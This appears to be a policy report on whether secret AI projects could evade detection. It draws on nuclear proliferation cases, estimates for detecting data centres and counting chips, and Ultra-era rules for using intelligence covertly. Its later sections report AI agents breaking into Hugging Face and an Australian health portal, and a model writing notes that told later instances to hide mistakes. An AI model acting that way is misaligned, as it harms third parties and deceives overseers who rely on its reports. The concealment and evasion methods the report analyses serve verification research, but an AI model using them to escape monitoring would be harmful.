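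This argument is good for finished weapons but weaker for the plants that make their material. A state has most reason to hide a plant before it has a bomb, when other countries can still stop the work. Israel hid Dimona for this reason, and it bombed Syria's Al Kibar plant after finding it. A state can also announce a bomb without revealing all its factories.

Two of the six cases in the table also count against Baker's optimism. No foreign service is known to have identified the Yongbyon hall before North Korea showed it to visitors. Iraq might have kept its programme secret for several more years if it had not invaded Kuwait. Both secrets came out because of their own governments' choices, and more cautious governments might still be keeping such secrets.

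On the other hand, later inspections in South Korea and Egypt found only small-scale research that was not part of a weapons programme. If large secret programmes were common, some of these late discoveries should have been larger. There are probably few large weapons programmes that no foreign government suspects. Undiscovered plants within known programmes are more likely, and North Korea probably had at least one. Baker's point about deterrence doesn't apply well to a general AI system, which could be useful to its owner without anyone else knowing about it.

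### A model of hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help states hide weapons programmes and technologies that help others find them. AI, 3D printing and better design software could reduce the number of experts and the amount of conspicuous equipment a programme needs. AI could also help analysts search satellite images and trade records.

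The model gives each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because Allison and Herzog think governments mostly improve it in jumps after a crisis. Hiding starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. If P is the hiding score, D the detection score and g the growth rate, then:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

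Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes a secret attempt about once every 20 years. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. The first equation gives the crossing years for medium and fast growth.

| Growth of hiding technology | g | Hiding overtakes detection | Undetected attempts | With a crash programme to improve detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.23 | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
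| Medium | 0.33 | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.19 | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These results depend almost entirely on the crossing year. Once hiding is clearly ahead, the chance of detection soon falls to its minimum of 10%. Each remaining year then adds 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 attempts × 0.9). With slow growth, 3.7 years remain, which gives the 0.17 in the table. The crossing year depends on the starting scores and the ceiling, which Allison and Herzog chose because they seemed plausible. They present the model as a way to organise the argument rather than as a forecast.

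The numbers also fit the historical cases poorly. With today's scores of 20 and 50, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.999%, which is hard to believe given Iraq and Yongbyon. Allison and Herzog meant to match a detection rate of about 90%, but they took that figure from the IAEA's goal for noticing material missing from declared sites, an easier task than finding a secret plant.

They also compare their rate of attempts with the four clandestine efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024. This count leaves out any efforts that were never uncovered, so the true rate could be higher. When they assume that easier hiding tempts more states to try, the number of undetected attempts in the fast case rises from 0.40 to 1.44.

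The idea that detection improves in jumps is more convincing than the numbers, because the Additional Protocol came after inspectors had missed Iraq's programme. A state that hides its programme in a new way may therefore have several years before inspectors adapt.

### How long the sites stayed hidden

The United States got its first clear report of Dimona about two and a half years after construction began, and identified Al Kibar after about six years. Detecting Natanz may have taken only a year or two. No one is known to have detected the Yongbyon hall in the nineteen months before North Korea revealed it.

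The further delay before the public found out varied even more. For Dimona it was less than two weeks after the American agencies reached their conclusion, for Al Kibar about a year, and for Fordow perhaps several years. The delay depended on whether the governments that knew thought publicity would help them and whether an official like McCone talked to the press anyway, and it had little to do with how well the site was hidden.

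Satellites and aircraft were less decisive than people tend to assume. The Syrian and North Korean buildings stood in plain view for months or years, and Dimona's dome was useful evidence only once somebody had a reason to look at it.

Sites were more often discovered through their contact with outsiders. Dimona needed a French reactor and Norwegian heavy water, and the Americans learned of it from a contractor and a visiting professor. Al Kibar needed North Korean help, which American intelligence was already following. A plant that its own country can build and supply, and that gives off little heat, is much harder to find. A large data centre lacks the advantage of low heat, because it turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat.

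## Whether a large AI data centre can be hidden

A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which developers use to train AI, releases about five times as much heat as a reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year. It also needs chips that only a few factories in the world can make. It should therefore be easier to find than most secret nuclear plants. A state that has agreed to limit its AI work, and whose rivals are checking, would have to hide the whole site, but a company with well-known data centres needs to hide only what it is using some of its chips for.

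### What a training site gives away

A hidden data centre could be traced through its chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest details. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A covert project would therefore have to divert chips from the open supply. Smugglers have shown that this is possible, but each diverted chip leaves a discrepancy in somebody's records.

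A large AI data centre also leaves a trace in its electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts (MW). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at about 150 MW, including the rest of the servers and the network between them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 MW. This report uses 130 MW, which is between the two estimates and comes to about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

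This load is large but not unique. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that average 75 MW each, and the biggest can draw up to 500 MW. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding planned AI sites at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania to 7,400 MW each, or 57 times the working figure. A data centre's demand is unusually steady, which could make it stand out in a utility's records. But smelters and paper mills also run day and night, and an owner who generates power on site may not appear in those records.

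A data centre's cooling equipment is often the best clue from above. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers next to a building that small looks odd, because 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Construction leaves permits, company documents and a series of satellite pictures. Epoch AI has used all of these to catalogue large data centres. Specialised suppliers can also infer what a customer is building from what it orders. One reference design for only 8,192 chips includes 292 network switches, and a buyer who wants that many is probably building a large computing facility.

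Finally, a large data centre needs people to keep it running. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip run would stop about every half hour. Technicians would have to come and go constantly with spare parts, and any of them could reveal that the site exists.

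### How small a site investigators can find

Analysts often measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one H100 chip. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one kilowatt per unit. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site using them would need less electricity for the same computing power.

The last column is a rough calculation of how long each site would need for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in several proposed AI treaties. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes that 40% of this capacity does useful work.

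| H100-equivalents | Power | What the cooling looks like | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial plant | Reliable | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly reliable | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | Practically none | 800 years |

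The limit of about 10 MW rests on one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four that drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Their estimates become much less certain when an owner tries to hide a data centre. They think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents but cannot rule out hidden sites of that size.

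What an investigator can find also depends on access. Anyone with satellites can look for cooling towers without permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures from better angles, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. To get electricity records, an investigator needs the utility's cooperation. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm what is inside a suspected mountain site, but someone has to place them nearby. Monitoring internet traffic is of limited use because the distinctive exchanges between chips stay on the site's internal network.

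Combining detection methods helps because they fail in different ways. A site that looks like a warehouse may still use more electricity than a warehouse would. But a rival state would probably have only satellites and spies, and the earlier nuclear cases suggest that satellite pictures are of limited use until someone explains what they show.

### Counting the chips

An investigator can also start with all the chips ever made and subtract those whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

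The number of chips missing from the records gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If a million are missing, a hidden cluster can't contain many more than a million. The missing chips could just as well be spread over thousands of universities, small companies and warehouses, and some may be broken, so the number does not show that such a cluster exists. A single site with a million chips would also draw roughly 1,000 MW, which would make it very easy to notice, so the real limit for a single hidden site is probably much lower.

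The calculation also has a gap, because tracing a chip to its owner does not show where the chip is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites big enough to verify from public sources, contains 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. A company that openly bought half a million chips could put some of them in a secret building, and they would still count as traced.

The totals also depend on which chips are counted. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave China 4.6 million AI accelerators for 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The Chinese figure is about four times the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's data, presumably because the two counts treat weaker chips differently. The gap between them is larger than the million chips that are unaccounted for. CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate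 enough chips in one laboratory. It put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips each, so a tenth of the missing million would be enough for one.

### What a state could hide from inspectors

The most detailed public estimate of a covert AI project comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to control the speed of AI development together. They put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, and send new chips only to those sites. Each government assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

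The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. If both governments are competent, it estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials could still strongly suspect a site for years without such evidence, as happened with Soviet germ weapons.

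Other accounts of the plan give simpler numbers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is close to a worst case. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare.

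Even a small share of the world's chips could be a large number. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and 0.1% to 1.4% of that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The supplement's middle estimate was about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance that the other side might find the project. One branch of the scenario uses a figure of about 500,000.

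A covert project would progress slowly because it would have less computing power than the open projects. The open projects would use about half of the 200 million chips for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. Alexander reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself. The authors expect the covert project to get new ideas from the open projects, but not computing power. They therefore want the open projects to advance mainly by adding chips, so that there are fewer new ideas to copy.

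Chips also wear out. If most fail after about five years of heavy use, as one critic of the modelling expects, a ten-year covert project would need a second secret supply, and by then the deal would have closed most of the sources.

The estimate of a decade is more convincing as a comparison with open projects than as a guide to what a hidden project could build. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have five times as many chips as the leading American runs that CSIS describes, and could do 10²⁷ operations in about two months. It might never catch up with the best AI of the 2030s, but it could repeat the training of mid-2020s models many times. Half a million chips may be more than enough for a general AI system if such a system needs only the skill of an ordinary professional.

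The paper reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that more research could improve the analysis a good deal. One author thinks the other side would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips eventually, but is less confident about this than about the rest of the argument. This view seems right, because at one kilowatt each, the chips would draw 500 MW, as much as the largest American cryptocurrency mine. Better chips might cut the power to a half or a quarter of that, but the site would still be well above the size that satellites usually find.

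### Under the sea or under a mountain

A data centre under the sea would be hidden from cameras and have plenty of cold water for cooling. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder 36 metres underwater off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But the cylinder used only 240 kilowatts, far less than a large AI data centre needs, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

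Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in capsules on the seabed. Allowing for newer hardware, they assume the chips would need 150–200 MW, split among 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has verified an underwater capsule that powerful, but undersea cables already carry much larger loads, and cooling would be comparatively easy.

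Satellites would probably not notice the heat. If a current carries it away, the water warms by roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released per second, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site and d is the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW, a site 100 metres wide and mixing over 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming down to 0.3 °C. The sea surface varies by at least that much naturally, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the same kind of calculation gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a lake would be a poor hiding place.

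Listening for the capsules works a little better. Their transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away, though it would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to send an underwater vehicle to look.

An underwater site is much easier to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Observers can track these ships by their radio signals and with radar satellites. The site's capsules also need hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, which fewer than 20 countries can build. Maintenance is an even bigger problem. During a large training run, somebody has to unplug connectors and clean optical fibres by hand,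 and current capsules have to come to the surface for any repair. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and take a lot of time.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would do better with a mine, an excavated cavern or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can walk into all three. A state could pass off the digging as mining and generate power on site, while an industrial building could receive its equipment in normal deliveries. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but much less of their construction happens in public.

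An underground site still has to get rid of its heat. *AI 2040* imagines a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which is a good site because it supplies both electricity and cooling water. Removing 130 MW of heat takes about 31 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by one degree. In a river that carries 1,000 cubic metres a second, the temperature would rise by only 0.03 °C once the water had mixed. The dam's operators would have to account for the missing electricity, but the state that owns the dam also writes its production reports. *AI 2040* says the project would probably fail anyway, and the weakest point is likely to be the chips and the people.

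### Many small sites, and smaller training runs

A developer could also divide the work among smaller sites. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips have the same total computing power as one site of 100,000, and each would look like a hospital's air-conditioning plant. The chips have to exchange results during training, which is slower over long distances, but newer methods need less communication, so dividing the work is becoming easier. This is one reason many researchers would rather track chips than search for buildings.

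Splitting a data centre into many small sites also creates new risks of discovery. If investigators have a 3% chance of finding each of a hundred sites, and the chances are independent, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). That site's delivery records and staff might lead them to the rest, though finding it wouldn't automatically expose the others, because a small data centre full of AI chips could belong to almost anyone. Running a hundred sites also takes many more technicians and cover stories than running one.

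Better training methods make hiding easier without these drawbacks, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a rate invented for illustration, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four, when satellites would be nearly useless for finding it. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden sites to be the first part of an AI treaty to fail. Tracking newly made chips should keep working longer, because the number of chip factories doesn't depend on how many chips a violation takes. Alexander accepts that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, governments that distrust each other can no longer make a reliable deal.

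A sudden discovery could bring that day forward. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks whether a covert project could rush to develop a more brain-like architecture. The reply is that radical improvements have rarely worked with far less computing power than the frontier uses. This is a fair point about the past, but human researchers made those discoveries. A hidden project with half a million chips could use many of them to run AI researchers, and there is no track record to show how often those would make such discoveries.

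### Secret training inside a known data centre

Searching for hidden buildings would do little to reveal a secret model at a company that already has large data centres. Suppose the company openly owns a million H100-equivalents and sets aside a tenth of them for the model. On the assumptions in the table, that tenth could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in ten months. The company already has the chips, cooling towers and technicians, and its electricity bill would barely change if the chips would otherwise have been training an announced model.

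Rivals can estimate how many chips the company has, and so the maximum size of a secret training run. They could then subtract the chips it probably needs to serve customers to get a rough estimate of how many are left for research. But those chips are also used for failed experiments, safety tests and next year's product, not just any secret model. A sudden purchase might suggest a major new project, but AI companies now make huge purchases all the time.

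A company that rents its chips has a little less privacy, because the cloud provider knows how many it is using and for how long. The customer could split a large job into smaller ones to avoid attracting attention. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and propose a way for cloud providers to detect it. Their method is meant to catch developers who are avoiding regulation. It would not help a newspaper or a foreign government unless the provider shared its findings, and a company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider.

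Inspectors inside the building could learn much more. The proposed treaties would let them install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic next to the chips, and rerun parts of a declared training job to see whether the results match. Alexander thinks the necessary technology is one or two years away. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments would have to agree to all of this, and as of October 2026 none has let a rival's inspectors monitor its companies' chips.

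A state could use the same cover. If it has not accepted inspections, it can order a domestic AI company to run a secret project in a publicly known data centre, and it does not need a cavern or a dam. Foreign satellite images will show only a large AI company at work.

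## Using a secret system without revealing it

A company that secretly trains a model in a known data centre gets nothing from it until somebody uses it. But every use leaves evidence, such as a new product, an unusual profit or a break-in at another company, and outsiders may wonder what caused it. Whoever has a secret system must therefore decide how much of its value to give up to keep it hidden. British codebreakers faced this choice throughout the Second World War, and their written rules for it survive.

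### The rules for Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's most secure radio messages, especially those the Germans enciphered with the Enigma machine. Polish codebreakers first broke the military version of Enigma in December 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Bletchley Park, the country house where the British did their codebreaking, employed about 10,000 people.

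The Germans could have cut off Ultra, the intelligence from their decrypted messages, by changing their ciphers, so the British had to use it without revealing the source. They wrote strict rules, and the U.S. War Department (1943) agreed that American officers would follow them too. A commander could not attack a particular ship or land target that Ultra had revealed unless a reconnaissance aircraft or ground patrol had also been out, so that the enemy would have an innocent explanation for the attack. A "momentary tactical advantage" was not a good enough reason to risk the source.

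The rules also limited what subordinates could know. An order based on Ultra could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured it. Pilots, whom the enemy might capture and question, heard only details that a reconnaissance flight could have found. At each headquarters, only the commander and a few senior officers could see Ultra messages. A liaison officer normally brought each message, waited while the commander read it, then took it back and destroyed it.

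The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), written for the Pacific and Asia, were slightly more flexible. They accepted "other suitable camouflage measures" in place of reconnaissance. A theatre commander could also allow facts about enemy units to appear in ordinary reports once enough time had passed for the enemy to assume the facts came from another source.

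One well-known kind of cover was a flight that the enemy was meant to see. Iconic Machines' *Enigma* says that when Ultra gave the position of an Axis convoy in the Mediterranean, the British first sent an aircraft to fly over it openly and attacked only afterwards. The source is an anonymous website, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the practice it describes is what the written rules required.

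The cover stories also misled people on the Allied side. The British invented a master spy called Boniface, with a network of agents across Germany, and often credited him with information that came from codebreaking. In *ULTRA Memoir*, Lewis Powell, who served with an American bomber group, recalls thinking that some information came from British reconnaissance flights, though he did not really know. He may have been right, since those flights often supplied information.

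A cover story can stop working over time. Allied officers used to attribute intelligence from less secure field radio to a "reliable source". The enemy worked out what this meant, and a later instruction banned the phrase.

Because of this caution, commanders could not use the intelligence if nobody could supply a cover story in time, according to Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine*. The most famous example of intelligence going unused to protect the source is probably false. *Bletchley Park and ULTRA* recounts the claim of F. W. Winterbotham, the air force officer who supervised the distribution of Ultra, that Churchill knew about the German raid on Coventry in advance and left the city undefended. Historians now generally reject his claim.

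The Germans kept using Enigma until the end of the war, partly because of the rules and partly because they were overconfident. German codebreakers told interrogators after the war that they had known Enigma could be broken in theory but had thought it would take an impractical amount of work. Estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war range from about three months to four years.

The Soviet Union still learned that Britain had broken Enigma, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park, told Moscow. Reconnaissance flights could not hide the secret from a spy who could see the decrypted messages. But the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had good reason not to tell the Germans.

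The public heard nothing about ULTRA until the 1970s. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* traces the first revelations to Winterbotham and Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer. Winterbotham's book came out in 1974, 29 years after the war ended. At Grimes's preferred leak rate, 10,000 people would have a 30% chance of keeping a secret that long, so the silence is less surprising than it first seems. ULTRA's staff lived in a free country, unlike the staff of Biopreparat, though many of them knew only a small part of the work.

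### When caution is worth its cost

The rules for Ultra made sense partly because the British expected to need the source for years. Suppose a secret capability will have n chances to be useful before it loses its value for some other reason, such as the end of a war. If each use exposes it with probability q, and exposure makes it useless from then on, the expected number of uses is:

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q

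In an invented example, each careless use of a secret capability has a 5% chance of exposing it, and exposure ends its use. A cover story cuts the risk to 0.5%, but the holder can arrange one for only 60% of opportunities. With 100 opportunities, a careless holder gets about 20 uses on average, while a careful one, who acts only with a cover story, gets about 52. With only 10 opportunities, the careless holder gets about 8 and the careful one about 6.

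An AI company with a lead of a few months may be closer to the second case, especially if it plans to announce the model anyway. Exposure would also hurt it less than it would have hurt Bletchley Park. The Germans could have made the codebreaking useless by changing their ciphers, but a model would work just as well after a competitor heard of it, though the company might then face thieves, regulators or faster competition. The company therefore has less reason than the British had to pass up opportunities.

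### Models revealed by their results

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed something about their unreleased models by announcing what the models had done. In September OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI also said it had resolved more than 100 other open problems, but did not name them. Mathematicians complained that they could hardly check such claims without proofs, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

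On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they came from the same unnamed model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so these figures don't give a success rate.

Much of this work still needs checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Even for those results, mathematicians have to confirm that the code states the right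 theorem and that the result is new.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that OpenAI's outside advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the group itself called the release the start of a process. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it withheld the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thought people should treat this claim as unverified until they could use the model themselves. The manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI as a whole can do than of what the model can do without help.

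The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, has passed a much stricter check. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced the proof with Claude, released it as Lean code on 20 November. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the next day that the code states the classical hypothesis correctly and that the proof works. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, which their certificate does not mention. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and as of December nobody fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem.

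A proof does not show which model found it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's first announcement did not name the version of Claude, so readers could not tell whether he had used a publicly sold one. A company that wanted to hide a model could publish an occasional proof under a human mathematician's name. It could hardly do this with hundreds of results in one day or millions of lines of code. According to the timeline in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for only six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

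Alpöge was also unwilling to wait. He announced the proof four days after finishing it and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he suggested he had held it back until then. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* quotes him as saying, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." GCHQ's mathematicians waited more than twenty years for credit for public-key cryptography, but they had joined a secret service. A company that gives ambitious scientists a powerful secret model should expect them to want to publish.

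Published results also go out of date quickly. In August Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, but that it did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. This may well have been sincere, but anyone who relied on it in November would have badly underestimated what the company could do.

### Incidents that developers did not intend

Other unreleased models became known because they did things nobody had asked them to do. The table gives the dates for the main incidents of 2026. Both lags are counted from the end of the act, or from the earliest act if there were several.

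| Incident | Act | Developer discovered it | Public disclosure | Lag to discovery | Lag to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July by OpenAI, 16 July by the victim | 7 days | 8 days, or 3 by the victim |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear | 3 to 4 months |
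| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | By late September | Unclear | Under 5 months |
| OpenAI: six other cases | From October 2025 | Over several months | 16 September | Unclear | About 11 months |

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that AI agents had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose they were. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack the same day, without realising that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

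The model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal research model. OpenAI had not meant it for public use, and few of the company's own staff used it, according to CyberScoop. Most people outside the company had no reason to know it existed. The intrusion led OpenAI to describe the model publicly, including what it had trained the model to do.

The Medicare incident took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that an Australian minister released in November. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody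 read it for about a day and a half.

The Australian government then kept the incident quiet for nearly two weeks. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. Officials worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach until both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to notice the break-in. The Australians might never have found out without OpenAI's email.

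Less is known about the Anthropic and Google cases. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests went back to April and that one of the models was internal. The date of the Google case comes from *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, which says that Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May.

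The six other OpenAI cases came from training and evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes instances of one model that wrote notes telling later instances to hide mistakes. Such concealment makes secrecy harder for the developer, which cannot invent a cover story for something it doesn't know about. Under the Ultra rules, the commander-in-chief in the field was personally responsible for his forces' compliance with security. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after they finished.

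A system that acts on its own can therefore expose its developer even when every employee stays silent, but the incidents show that this can take months. A victim has to notice the intrusion, recognise that an AI did it, and trace the AI to a company. Hugging Face managed the first two steps within days, while the Australian government missed the first. The Hugging Face incident is the only one in the table in which the victim clearly spoke before the developer did. The table leaves out any incidents that neither victims nor developers have noticed, so the true lags are probably longer on average. OpenAI had also decided to publish such cases voluntarily, before any formal industry standard for reporting them existed, which a covert project would not do.

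### How visible different uses are

Published science is the most visible of the likely uses, but the developer can choose what to publish and when. It can wait until somebody else could plausibly have made the discovery, as the Allies did with old information about enemy units. If the model finds a better battery or a new drug, the developer could announce it as the work of a human laboratory. The cover would fail if the developer announced too many discoveries in unrelated fields, because no ordinary laboratory does that.

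Trading is harder to see. The people on the other side of a trade see an order but not the reasoning behind it, and Renaissance Technologies, a secretive investment firm, has long made money from methods it does not explain. Unusual success does show up in the accounts. The Sharpe ratio, S, is a trader's average yearly profit above what a safe investment would earn, divided by how much that profit varies from year to year. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation after about (2/S)² years of results, which is four years for a good trader with a ratio of 1 and three months for an extraordinary system with a ratio of 4. But only the owner, the broker and perhaps a regulator see the accounts, which would show that the trader was exceptional but not why. A secret AI could probably earn a lot this way before anyone guessed the reason, though very large trades move prices and attract attention.

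Cyber operations give the target evidence directly. A state that plans its attacks can follow something like the rules for Ultra by attacking only targets that it could have reached with a stolen password. A single operation may then reveal nothing, but the risk grows with repetition. If each operation has a 2% chance of exposing the system behind it, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 operations exposes it is about 87%.

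The least visible use is research inside the company, where the system helps build its successor. Outsiders would mainly see faster progress, which they could attribute to more chips or better staff unless an employee talked to a reporter. This is probably also one of the most valuable uses for a frontier project. The British could not keep their use of Ultra internal in this way, because the intelligence was useful only when it changed what their forces did.

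The incidents in the table show the limits of keeping a system's work internal, because all of them began with models that were in training, under test or doing internal research. Internal work stays hidden only as long as the system cannot reach anyone else's computers. A developer could disconnect the system from the internet, but the system could then no longer do some of the research the developer wanted. The developer would also need another way to pay for the research, because a system that only helps to build its successor has no customers.

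## What has leaked from AI laboratories

Some unreleased models have become known because of what they did, because people talked about them, or because a company put its own secrets online by mistake. Named models at OpenAI and Anthropic provide the most direct evidence of how long a powerful AI can stay unknown. In the two cases with the best-documented dates, the public heard of the model within about a month of the first known internal date, but learned little beyond that it existed and that insiders were impressed by it.

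### Claude Mythos and the wrong setting

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide use inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so staff first spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage the company's own systems, a check Anthropic had never done before.

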